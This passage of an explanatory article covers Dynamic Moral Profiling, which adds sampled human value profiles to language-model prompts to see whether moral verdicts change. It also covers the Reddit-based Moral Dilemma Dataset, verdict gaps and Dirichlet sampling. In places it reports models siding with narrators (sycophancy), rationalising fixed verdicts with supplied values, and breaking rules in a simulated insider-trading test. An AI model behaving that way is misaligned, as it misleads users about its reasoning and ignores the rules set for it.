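# Prompting language models with sampled human value profiles, and testing whether their moral verdicts really change

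## What value profiles are for, and the worry about them

A value profile describes what someone cares about, written as a list of weighted values or a few lines of prose. Researchers add these profiles to a large language model's prompt before asking it a moral question. They do this because a model asked the same moral question many times tends to give one answer and justify it with a few values, whereas people disagree and appeal to many. If each repetition uses a different profile, and the profiles reflect what real people care about, the model's answers might vary the way people's do. The best-known method of this kind is Dynamic Moral Profiling (DMP), which Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*.

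### One dilemma, many answers

Their paper opens with a family quarrel. The narrator's brother has got into graduate school and wants help paying for it. The narrator could afford to help but has two children, and refuses. The question is whether the refusal is acceptable.

In one of the four sample answers printed beside the dilemma, the narrator is in the right because a parent owes more to their children than to a brother. In the other three, the narrator is in the wrong. One of these cites family coming first and a once-in-a-lifetime chance, another cites setting the children an example, and the third cites the narrator's ability to pay without putting the children at risk.

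Each answer consists of a verdict on the moral question, here "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a rationale, meaning the written reasons given for it. Three of the sample answers share a verdict, but their rationales hardly overlap.

A model asked the same question repeatedly usually gives less varied answers. In an invented but typical run, it calls the narrator's behavior acceptable three times, first because the narrator may decide how to spend the money, then because the narrator's own children need care, and then because nobody has to fund an adult sibling's choices. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often gave a single verdict on dilemmas that divided people evenly.

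People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which someone offers an excuse involving a toll booth and a stolen car. People and models all rejected the excuse, so a comparison of verdicts alone would show perfect agreement. But most people rejected it because it had no bearing on the duty in question, while the models classified the case as morally wrong, apparently in response to the theft.

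### Why a model's prior judgment is a probability

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Then it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same prompt can yield different answers. The number T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model uses its unadjusted probabilities. As T approaches 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, and raising T above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

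Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8 and "unacceptable" 0.2 at temperature T = 1. The probability of "acceptable" rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. At T = 0 the model answers "acceptable" every time, so an observer who saw only the answers could not distinguish it from a model that gave "acceptable" a probability of 0.99 at T = 1.

A single answer is a poor measure of how likely a model was to give each option. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a model that always outputs the likelier of two nappy brands. A price cut that raises one brand's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the model's choice, but one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 does not, although the shift is more than twenty times as large. Value profiles raise the same problem, because a profile can flip a verdict by changing the model's probabilities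 only slightly, or change them a lot without flipping it.

For this reason, the model's prior judgment has to be expressed as a rate. This baseline verdict is how often the model answers "acceptable" with no profile in the prompt. A researcher can estimate it by asking the model many times, or read it from the token probabilities if the provider exposes them. Sun and Zhang prove that the two methods converge on the same number when sampling at temperature 1.

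How much repeated answers vary depends on the model and the task. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, three times each, at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports less variation. It tested ten configurations of five models on 100 scenarios, and the yes-or-no verdict varied on between zero and seven of them. Some of those configurations ran at temperature 0, which should remove the variation altogether, but small differences remained.

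Temperature can matter far more than this leftover noise. In a simulated insider-trading scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at T = 0 and in 53.3% at T = 0.6. Repeated batches at any one temperature differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points. A baseline verdict therefore describes a model at a particular temperature, which researchers cannot always choose. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores user-supplied temperatures, according to the model-access service OpenRouter.

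The spread that sampling produces is not a stand-in for human disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) explains that people disagree because they differ in background and in how they read a situation, whereas temperature only changes how evenly a model spreads its draws.

The two can still look alike in the statistics. Russo and colleagues measure the verdict gap, which is the absolute difference between the share of people who say "acceptable" and the share of model answers that do. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap fell from 34 percentage points at temperature 0 to 25 at temperature 1, even though the model had received no new information about human values.

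### Three things pluralism can mean

Whether a model should give a wider spread of answers depends on what it is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can fairly represent disagreement.

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political scientist's term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the brother, the model would lay out the case for paying and the case for refusing.
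- Steerable pluralism: the model takes on a perspective that someone specifies, and its answer faithfully reflects that perspective. Asked to judge as a person who puts family loyalty first, it would judge the refusal as such a person would.
- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. If 60% of that population finds the refusal acceptable, so do about 60% of the model's answers.

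For an Overton answer, someone must decide which views count as reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance. Steering a model by broad labels encourages stereotypes. A distributional model repeats common opinions more often than rare ones, even when the common ones are harmful. It also needs a target population, which a general-purpose chatbot does not obviously have.

DMP aims at the distributional kind through the steerable kind. It samples a profile from the values that people cite on a given topic, asks the model to judge by that profile, and repeats this once for every human verdict on the dilemma. If the steering fails, a match in the totals must have another cause. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) takes steering to mean that a model adopts the target policy and does more than mimic its surface outputs, which is a demanding standard. In one domain it studied, models made about equally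 accurate decisions despite very different scores for how they reached them.

### The worry

The main danger, which Russo and colleagues acknowledge, is that models could "retain their original judgment while merely justifying it" with the values supplied. This is possible because the profiles show how often people invoke each value but not which verdict on a dilemma is right. Russo and colleagues added the quoted sentence after July 2025, when they posted a version of the paper that describes the same method without it.

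This failure is called rationalisation, where the model gives reasons drawn from the profile for a verdict it would have reached without the profile. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's similar account of human morality, in which quick intuitions drive most judgments and deliberate reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards.

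The brother's case shows how easy rationalisation would be. Concern for the narrator's children appears on both sides of the sample answers, once as a reason to keep the money and once as a reason to set an example by giving it away. A profile that puts heavy weight on parental responsibility is therefore compatible with either verdict, and a fluent writer can use it to justify whichever one they would have reached anyway. I suspect the same is true of most common values.

 

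Models do something similar in other tasks. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had models compare pairs of summaries labelled to show whether a language model or an older program had written each one. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts. In the cases where the verdict stayed the same, they measured how far the explanation shifted towards the false label, and found substantial rationalisation of this sort. Judging summaries is not moral judgment, but the pattern carries over, in that information in the prompt can change a model's explanation without changing its decision.

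### Four questions inside one

"Did the judgment change?" sounds like a single question. It runs together at least four:

1. Does the verdict differ from the baseline verdict?
2. Does it differ because of the profile's content?
3. Does it move as verdicts move among people who hold those values?
4. Does the written reasoning help to produce it?

The comparison with the baseline needs enough answers to distinguish a real change from chance. The dataset behind DMP has an average of 32 human verdicts per dilemma, which means about 32 model calls. If a model's baseline is 50%, two batches of 32 calls with the same prompt will differ by about ten percentage points on average by chance, so a change of that size on one dilemma is not evidence that the profile had an effect.

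Even a real change may have nothing to do with the values in the profile. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, the separate block of text in which developers set a model's general behaviour, 22.5% of verdicts changed, compared with 4 to 13% on plain repetition. A long list of numbered values could also change verdicts, whatever the numbers were. This matters especially for the verdict gap, because on a dilemma that divides people evenly, a model that chose by coin toss would match the split in their verdicts almost perfectly.

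Suppose the content does matter. The verdict may still move in the wrong direction, or too far. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, put this as "Movement Is Not Fidelity" and propose a simple check, which compares two distances:

Δ = D(baseline, people) − D(model with profile, people)

Here "people" means those who fit the profile, and D is any measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. A positive Δ means the profile brought the model closer to those people. Suppose the model calls the refusal acceptable 90% of the time at baseline, and people who prize autonomy do so 80% of the time. A profile heavy on autonomy raises the model's rate to 100%. The model has responded to the value in the direction one might expect, but its distance from those people has grown from 10 points to 20, so Δ is −10.

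Totals can hide such errors completely. Wu and Bodhwani constructed an example in which half of a population chooses an option 80% of the time and the other half chooses it 20% of the time, but a model swaps the two rates. The real and predicted totals are both 50%, so the verdict gap is zero even though the model is wrong about both halves.

DMP's prompt asks for the verdict first and the rationale second. A model produces each token from the text before it, so the printed rationale cannot have influenced the verdict, though a model that reasons at length before it answers may have worked through the values earlier. The order does matter, since 22.8% of verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first. When the verdict comes first, a profile could shift verdicts as it should even though the printed rationale had no effect on them. That would be a fault in the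 explanation, but not rationalisation as defined above, because the verdict would have been different without the profile.

### Following a profile and changing one's mind

Four positive answers would not show that the model had changed its own view. DMP's prompt instructs the model that its judgment should be "guided entirely by this profile". A model that complies has followed an instruction, much as a debater can argue well for an assigned side. Wu and Bodhwani note that this kind of conditioning doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. If the next prompt omits the profile, the model returns to its baseline verdict.

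A model's compliance with a value profile is enough to reproduce a population's spread of answers, but not to make its unprompted advice draw on more values. The published results on DMP concern only how well it reproduces the spread of answers.

It is also unclear how much of a view the models have to change. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, across many pairs, and checked whether the choices fitted any consistent ranking of values. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the individual sets of choices. The baseline verdict is therefore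 best read as how often a model gives an answer under stated conditions, since the evidence does not show that the answer is the model's conviction.

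## Collecting human judgments and turning reasons into a list of values

Testing whether a model's moral answers vary as people's do requires a record of what people answered and why. Russo and colleagues built such a record, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, from one online forum. Models are tested on how well they match the human verdicts in it, and the values in DMP's profiles come from the reasons people gave.

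### Posts and replies from a single forum

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with an explanation and a verdict, such as "not the asshole" (NTA) or "you're the asshole" (YTA). Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies. They report an average of 42 replies per post, but these totals give about 30.

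The forum is useful mainly because its disputes are real. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* that moral psychologists typically use hypothetical scenarios, often about extreme acts such as murder or incest. Forum posts are about everyday matters such as rent, weddings and washing machines, and each one attracts many verdicts. Earlier work on the forum usually reduced those verdicts to one label per post, but Russo and colleagues kept them all, which lets them compare the spread of human answers with the spread of a model's.

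They simplified the verdicts to two, changing NTA to "acceptable" and YTA to "unacceptable", and dropped the three rarer options: everyone is at fault, nobody is, or the post contains too little information. By their count those options made up only 1.4% of replies, so the loss is small, but the data can't represent the view that nobody did anything wrong.

### Rewriting the posts

When given raw posts, models tend to side with whoever is telling the story, which is known as sycophancy. They were also trained on a great deal of Reddit, so they might recall how such threads usually end instead of judging the case. To reduce both problems, the team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post as a plain story without the forum's vocabulary.

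The retelling greatly reduced the sycophancy. The team measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

On the original posts, the divergence between models and people was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but above 0.35 when more than 90% opposed the narrator. After the rewrite, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14. For example, if 95% of people condemn the narrator and their answers are P, a divergence of 0.35 means that the model condemns the narrator about 59% of the time, and a divergence of 0.12 means about 77%.

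The drawback is that the commenters judged the original post, while the models judged the retelling. One of the five retellings printed in the paper is about a 16-year-old cashier whose 20-year-old sister, a supervisor at the same shop, files a disciplinary report against her over a rule she didn't know about. The commenters were all judging the sister who wrote the post, but a reader can't tell from the retelling which sister that was. The models have to say whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, and a model that takes the cashier to be the main actor could easily reach the opposite verdict from one that picks the supervisor.

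Russo and colleagues checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts. They recruited 100 people and showed each five dilemmas, either in the original wording or as retellings. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many people were involved and which action was being judged. Among people who read retellings, between 86% and 92% of answers matched the most common answer from people who read the originals.

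That is good evidence that the retellings kept the plots, but we can infer little from it about blame, because nobody asked the participants for a verdict. A retelling can keep every event and still make the narrator look better or worse, for example by leaving out a sarcastic remark. Collecting new verdicts on a few hundred retellings would show whether the changes affected blame. Outsiders can't compare the retellings with the original posts, because the team released only the retellings to protect the posters' privacy.

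### A filter that kept 7.2%

In the second step, the team addressed memorisation by asking GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling still resembled content from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged.

It's hard to know what this filter selected for. The team reports no test on dilemmas from elsewhere, so the rate of false alarms is unknown, and a model that flagged texts at random 58% of the time would also have kept 7.2% of them. A model could also recognise the forum's style without remembering a particular thread. The posts' dates probably offer better protection against memorisation, because the first version of Russo and colleagues' paper says the posts appeared after the training data of the study's GPT models ended. Newer models may have trained on these threads, so anyone repeating the study today would need fresh posts.

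The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, 32 per dilemma. The team sorted the dilemmas by consensus level, the share of people on the majority side, into five bands from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, with 323 or 324 dilemmas in each. Fixed-width bands rarely come out this even by chance, and the paper doesn't explain the even split. Because of it, dilemmas that divide people sharply, however rare on the forum, count as much as near-unanimous ones in every average that follows.

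### From reasons to 60 values

The next task was to turn free-text reasons into values that could be counted. There was one reason to build a fine-grained list from the comments themselves, although a ready-made list would have been easier. Moral Foundations Theory, for instance, sorts moral concerns into six broad domains such as care, fairness and loyalty, but Yudkin and colleagues found that several common types of everyday dilemma, including giving away a secret and failing to do what a relative expects, had almost no correlation with any of them.

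Russo and colleagues extracted the values with a model that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope*. Sorensen's team had GPT-4 write 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations, then trained a much smaller model on this data. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the items. Given the situation "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", the model lists honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts in its favour.

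Sorensen and colleagues' model is designed to list values relevant to a situation, but Russo and colleagues gave it people's and models' rationales. It can therefore pick up values that the writer mentioned only to dismiss. "Family comes first" and "being family doesn't entitle him to your money" could both come out as "family". The model can also mark whether a value supports or opposes an action, but Russo and colleagues had it output only values, and DMP's profiles contain only their names and weights, so that information is lost. The 91% approval rate applies to GPT-4's lists for situations, and Russo and colleagues report no similar check on forum comments.

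The extraction produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them far too specific, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". The team reduced them in three steps.

First, an embedding model turned each expression into a long list of numbers, so that expressions with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm then merged the nearest expressions, and after them the nearest groups, until 73 clusters remained. The usual measure of how well such clusters hold together is the silhouette score. For each item it compares a, the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

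s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that items lie on the borders between clusters. The average here was 0.09, the score of an item whose own cluster is only 9% closer than the next one. The expressions therefore don't fall into natural groups, and someone had to choose the boundaries.

GPT-4o-mini first named each cluster, removed duplicates and moved expressions that seemed out of place. Five student research assistants then reviewed the result and could merge, split or rearrange the clusters. Four of the five ended up with the same 60 values.

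That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the instructions estimated only 30 to 45 minutes for the whole task. Reading all 3,783 expressions in 45 minutes would mean reading 84 a minute. The four assistants more likely accepted most of the list they were given than independently drew the same 60 boundaries in such ambiguous data.

The list also has flaws. It includes both "welfare" and "well-being", and it treats care, compassion, nurturing, consideration, thoughtfulness and sensitivity as separate values. The printed version has 59 entries and omits honesty, which is among the ten most common values for both people and models. These flaws don't make the list useless, since any list of values involves arbitrary boundaries. But overlapping entries affect measured diversity, because a group that varies its wording will appear to hold more values than a group that always uses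 the same word.

### Measuring the two gaps

In symbols, the verdict gap for one dilemma is

G = |h − m|

where h and m are the shares of "acceptable" among people's answers and the model's. If 18 of 32 people accept the brother's refusal (56%) and the model does so in 30 of 32 calls (94%), the gap is 37.5 percentage points.

Two samples of 32 from the same population differ by about 8 points by chance, averaged over the five consensus bands. This is the noise floor, so even a perfect model would not score zero.

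For value diversity the team used normalised Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly mentions spread over the list. They print no formula, but the standard one is

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k / ln K

where p_k is the share of mentions that go to value k, and K is the number of values on the list. H is 0 if every mention goes to one value and 1 if all values get equal shares. Take a list of just four values. If people's mentions split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, H is 0.92. If a model's mentions split 90, 10, 0 and 0%, H is 0.23. The length of the list matters, and with K = 60 the same two patterns would score only 0.31 and 0.08.

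Entropy doesn't depend on which values people and models mention. A model that cited punctuality, aesthetics and animal welfare equally often when discussing the brother's tuition fees would score well. High diversity therefore doesn't show that a model's reasons make sense or resemble people's reasons.

### How far apart models and people were

Russo and colleagues tested ten models from six families without any value profile. They also tried a panel, which pooled different models' answers to the same dilemma, and prompts that gave the model a demographic persona. The table shows their average verdict gaps at temperature 1, beside two reference points calculated from the consensus bands.

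| Source of the answers | Average verdict gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Perfect match with people, sampling noise only | about 8 (calculated) |
| Panel of models | 22 |
| OpenAI models | 23–25 |
| Coin toss on every dilemma | about 25 (calculated) |
| Demographic personas | 27–29 |
| Claude models | 29–33 |
| Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DBRX models | 31–34 |

A coin toss ignores the dilemma and gives "acceptable" half the time. On a dilemma where 75% of people agree, which is about the average consensus level in this dataset, it misses by 25 points. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would also miss by about 25 points. The best single models had roughly the same average gap as these two trivial strategies.

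The models matched people closely where at least 90% agreed, which random guessing could not do, but matched them less well where people disagreed. In the most divided band, the gap was about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the panel. Random guessing would produce a gap close to the noise floor there, and a model that always gave the same verdict would miss by 40 to 60 points. The models' gaps were between these two, which fits the finding that they often, though not always, settled on a single answer. The gap in the divided bands matters most for a method meant to reproduce disagreement.

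The models' reasons were also more concentrated than people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, against 5.5% of people's.

Within a single dilemma, the difference was smaller. Average entropy was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the team divided entropy by ln 60, these averages correspond to about ten equally common values per dilemma for people and between six and seven for models. The contrast with the top-ten shares suggests that people use different values from one dilemma to the next, while models reuse the same few.

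Part of the breadth of values found in human comments could be an artefact. The extraction model learned from GPT-4's writing, so it may identify values more reliably in a model's tidy prose than in a sarcastic comment. Wrong labels would then make people look more diverse than they are.

The list of values that models neglect most is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Inclusivity tops the list, with people mentioning it 41% more often than models do. But values outside the models' top ten account for about 65% of people's mentions and only 18% of models' mentions, so at least one of those values must have a share among people more than three times its share among models. The 41% must come from a different kind of count, and it's safer not to rely on it.

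### Newer models

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used the same gap measure on 25 models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team is asks whether to admit it. Ten people chose the better action in each case, and each model answered 20 times at temperature 1.

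If anything, the models collapsed onto one answer more strongly. Where people split evenly, many models had a gap close to 50 points, the largest possible. On average, more than 91% of a model's repeated answers to such a question agreed. Asking different models didn't help much, since single answers from ten models of different families still agreed more than 83% of the time. This may explain why Russo and colleagues' panel did only slightly better than its best members.

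When 80 to 90% of raters preferred one action, even the larger models leaned the other way in 15 to 20% of cases. For example, nine in ten raters thought the frightened manager should hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

These questions cover empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and the handling of emotions, so they test advice rather than moral verdicts. The models were also told to choose one option. Taubenfeld and colleagues call the gap a diagnostic and don't argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population. Even so, newer models still show the pattern.

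*Agreement Is Not Alignment* provides the best recent evidence on reasons. It had people and models choose from a fixed list of ten moral principles, which avoids the extraction problem. It measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that two respondents share divided by the number that either of them picked. On everyday moral questions, the overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), even though the models come from three different companies. The study had only five human annotators, so the figure for people could easily shift with a different group.

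The way researchers ask for reasons also affects which values they find. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models list the considerations that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. Lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' considerations, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72% against the philosophers' criteria. The measure may be lenient, because a model with only three billion parameters covered 81%. Russo and colleagues instead asked for a "concise explanation" after each verdict, which has room for only a few values. The narrow range they found shows which values models mention first, and models may well be able to name many others.

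### Which way does the forum lean?

The first version of Russo and colleagues' paper reports that 63% of replies are favourable to the narrator and 27% unfavourable, but the final version reverses these figures. In both versions they add up to 90%, although the dataset contains only two verdicts.

Other counts support the first version. Yudkin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021 and found that 31% of verdicts on an average post were negative, after weighting each comment by its votes. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), the top-voted comment cleared the narrator in 76.4% of 10,826 later posts and blamed the narrator in 17%. The severe filter could have changed the mix, but the two versions give the same two numbers in swapped positions, which looks much more like a slip in the text. The verdict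 gaps are identical in both versions, which also suggests that the underlying data didn't change.

Anyone who reuses the dataset should still check how the human labels are coded. If 80% of human verdicts and 80% of a model's verdicts are "acceptable", the gap is zero, but reversing the human labels would make it 60 points. The direction of the labels also affects how to interpret the models' errors. In the first version of their paper, Russo and colleagues noted that when models defaulted to a single verdict, it was usually "acceptable". The final version omits this remark. On a forum where people mostly judge the narrator's behavior acceptable, that default would often look like agreement.

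### Whose values these are

All the verdicts come from people who chose to comment on one English-language forum. Yudkin and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29. They also asked online workers to judge 5,090 of the posts, and the workers' verdicts correlated with the forum's at 0.59. This correlation is substantial but leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, so the forum's verdicts are a reasonable guide to what other Americans think but a poor substitute for surveying them.

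Culture probably matters even more. Among the 29 types of dilemma that Yudkin and colleagues identified, forum users were most forgiving of failing to do what someone expects in a relationship, with only 24% negative verdicts. The refusal to pay for a brother's degree is one such case. People in societies that put more weight on family duties might well judge it more harshly. Russo and colleagues accept that their data probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms, and their value list and its frequencies have the same limit.

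A deeper problem is that people's stated reasons may not reveal the values behind their verdicts. Jonathan Haidt's 2001 account of moral judgment, which puts intuition before reasoning, suggests that they often don't. Part of his evidence was an experiment in which people condemned a story of supposedly harmless incest, ran out of reasons, and kept their verdict. Critics replied that many participants didn't believe the story was harmless, so they did have a reason. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom added that people can reason in advance and so shape their later intuitions. Haidt's account also left room for reasons to change other people's minds, which happens on a forum where everyone can read earlier replies.

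If Haidt is even partly right, counting the values in comments measures which justifications people find presentable. Those counts would still be a fair target for a model's rationales, but a weaker basis for a profile meant to guide a verdict, because the values might not have guided the human verdicts either. The comments don't show whether they did, since each commenter gave one verdict on one version of the story, and nobody knows what verdict they would have given if they had held different values.

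## Sampling profiles and writing the prompt

DMP turns the counts of people's values into prompts. Every call uses the same dilemma and instructions, and only the value profile changes.

### The algorithm

The procedure that Russo and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs across all the human rationales. Call these overall frequencies G₀.
2. For each topic t, such as family or money, draw a distribution of values Gₜ from Dirichlet(αG₀).
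3. For a dilemma on topic t with N human verdicts, sample N value profiles from Gₜ.
4. Scale the weights in each profile so that they add up to 1.
5. Put each profile into its own prompt together with the dilemma, and ask the model for a verdict and a rationale.

The verdict gap is then calculated as usual from the share of the N answers that are "acceptable". A full run over the dataset takes 51,776 model calls.

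Step 3 produces one profile per human verdict, but the profiles don't correspond to individual commenters. They are population-level profiles, drawn from the value frequencies of a whole group. The procedure also works with other lists of values. Russo and colleagues ran it again with the six moral foundations in place of their 60 values.

### The Dirichlet distribution

A topic's distribution of values is a list of 60 shares that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over such lists, so each draw from it is a complete list.

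MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, compare the Dirichlet distribution to a factory that makes biased dice. Each die has its own bias, but dice from the same factory are somewhat alike. In DMP, each topic is a die with 60 sides, and rolling it gives a value that someone might cite on that topic. G₀ describes the average die, and the concentration parameter α sets how closely the dice match that average.

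In symbols, the probability density of a list of shares p is

P(p) ∝ Π_k p_k^(αm_k − 1)

where p_k is the share of value k in the topic and m_k is its share in G₀. Averaged over many topics, p_k equals m_k. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

SD(p_k) = √( m_k (1 − m_k) / (α + 1) )

Autonomy makes up 5.5% of people's mentions. At α = 10, which Russo and colleagues use, the standard deviation of its share is √(0.055 × 0.945 / 11) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other settings. Its last column gives the probability that two random mentions within one topic are of the same value, assuming the 50 rarer values are equally common.

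| α | Standard deviation of autonomy's share (points) | Chance that two mentions name the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 51% |
| 10 | 7 | 11% |
| 50 | 3 | 4% |
| No difference between topics | 0 | 2% |

Autonomy's share averages 5.5%, so it can't fall 7 points below average, and the variation has to be lopsided. Autonomy almost disappears from many topics and dominates a few. At α = 10, it would get less than 1% of mentions in about three topics in ten. A value of average frequency, with one mention in 60, has about an even chance of falling below 0.1% in a given topic. This setting produces topics in which about ten values account for most of the mentions, although Russo and colleagues describe it as allowing "moderate deviation" from G₀.

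Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes a few lines of code. Frigyik, Kapila and Gupta (2010), in *Introduction to the Dirichlet Distribution and Related Processes*, compare three methods, one of which uses the gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers. Suppose there were only three values, with overall shares of 50, 30 and 20%, and α were 10. The program draws one number for each value, from gamma distributions that average 5, 3 and 2. If it gets 6.1, 2.0 and 1.9, it divides each by their sum of 10, which gives shares of 61, 20 and 19% for the topic.

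### One profile and its prompt

For example, the topic of the dilemma about the narrator who refuses to pay for a brother's degree might have this distribution over values (the numbers are invented): family 25%, autonomy 20%, parental responsibility 15%, compassion 10%, and 30% for the other 56 values together.

The program draws twelve values according to these shares: family five times, autonomy three times, compassion twice, and parental responsibility and stability once each. It keeps the three most frequent values and divides their counts by their total, ten, which gives family 0.5, autonomy 0.3 and compassion 0.2. Parental responsibility is the third most common value in the topic, but this profile leaves it out by chance, and the next may well include it.

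In condensed and reworded form, the prompt would then look like this:

> You judge moral questions by your own value profile, which scores 60 values from 0 (irrelevant to you) to 1 (as important as anything can be). Your profile scores family 0.5, autonomy 0.3, compassion 0.2 and all other values 0. Base your judgment on this profile alone. Decide whether the main actor in the following dilemma behaves acceptably or unacceptably. State your verdict, then explain it briefly. The dilemma is that the narrator's brother has a place at graduate school and asks for help with the fees. The narrator could afford to help but has two children, and refuses.

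As in DMP's own prompt, the verdict comes before the rationale.

The profile describes a strange person. A commenter who mentions three values may still care about the other 57, but a score of 0 marks them as irrelevant. Here those include parental responsibility and child welfare, even though the dilemma is about a parent with two children.

The underlying problem is that DMP converts how often people mention a value into how much an imaginary person cares about it. Autonomy could make up 5.5% of mentions because one person in eighteen cares about nothing else, or because everyone gives it a little weight. Short profiles are closer to the first case, since few of them contain autonomy but those that do give it a lot of weight.

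The scores also fit the scale badly. DMP's weights add up to 1, but the prompt defines 1 as the utmost importance a single value can have. In the example, the leading value gets only 0.5. If the scores of all 60 values added up to 1, the average would be 0.017, which, taken literally, describes someone who cares about almost nothing. Dividing each weight by the largest would fix this, and the example would become family 1, autonomy 0.6 and compassion 0.4.

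### What it means to fit a topic

Anyone rerunning DMP has to reconstruct parts of it. The paper by Russo and colleagues contains no link to code, and its proceedings page lists only the paper and a checklist, so the points below are inferences from the text.

The most important one concerns step 2. Russo and colleagues write that they "fit" a distribution for each topic, but the only formula they give is Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). This is a prior, which describes what topics might look like before anyone examines the data on a particular topic.

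If the program draws only from the prior, the draw carries no information about the topic. The lists for weddings and for workplaces would differ only by chance, and swapping them would not make the profiles less accurate. If family is a value of average frequency, it has an even chance of being almost absent from the topic of family disputes. The profiles would still vary, and a model might still give more varied answers, but not because the profiles reflect what people cite on each topic.

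A fit in the usual sense would combine the prior with the topic's own counts. MacKay and Peto show that α then acts as a stock of imaginary observations added to the real ones. If people cite value k in n_k of a topic's n mentions, the estimate of its share is

(n_k + αm_k) / (n + α)

and the prior's weight in that estimate is α / (n + α). Say that family makes up 1.5% of mentions overall but 120 of the 1,000 mentions in one topic. The estimate is 11.9% at α = 10 and 11.5% at α = 50. The prior's weight has risen from about 1% to about 5%, and the profiles would hardly change.

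Russo and colleagues don't say how many topics they used, but the real counts were probably at least this large. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, identified 47 topics in older posts from the same forum. If the 51,776 rationales in the Moral Dilemma Dataset fell into that many topics, the average topic would have about 1,100 rationales, and with thousands of mentions, α would have almost no effect.

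Yet Russo and colleagues report that the verdict gap changed considerably when they varied α between 1 and 50. A proper fit to a thousand mentions shouldn't be that sensitive to α, but random draws from the prior could be. Very small topics could also produce this sensitivity, since with only 50 mentions the prior's weight would rise from 17% at α = 10 to 50% at α = 50. But each dilemma has 32 rationales, so a topic that small would contain only one or two dilemmas.

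The profiles were probably drawn from the prior, which would undercut describing them as "topic-sensitive". However, the program might have combined the counts with the prior in some unreported way. Checking the topic distributions would settle the question, because if the topics had been fitted to the data, the family topic should put far more weight on family than G₀ does.

### Other gaps in the description

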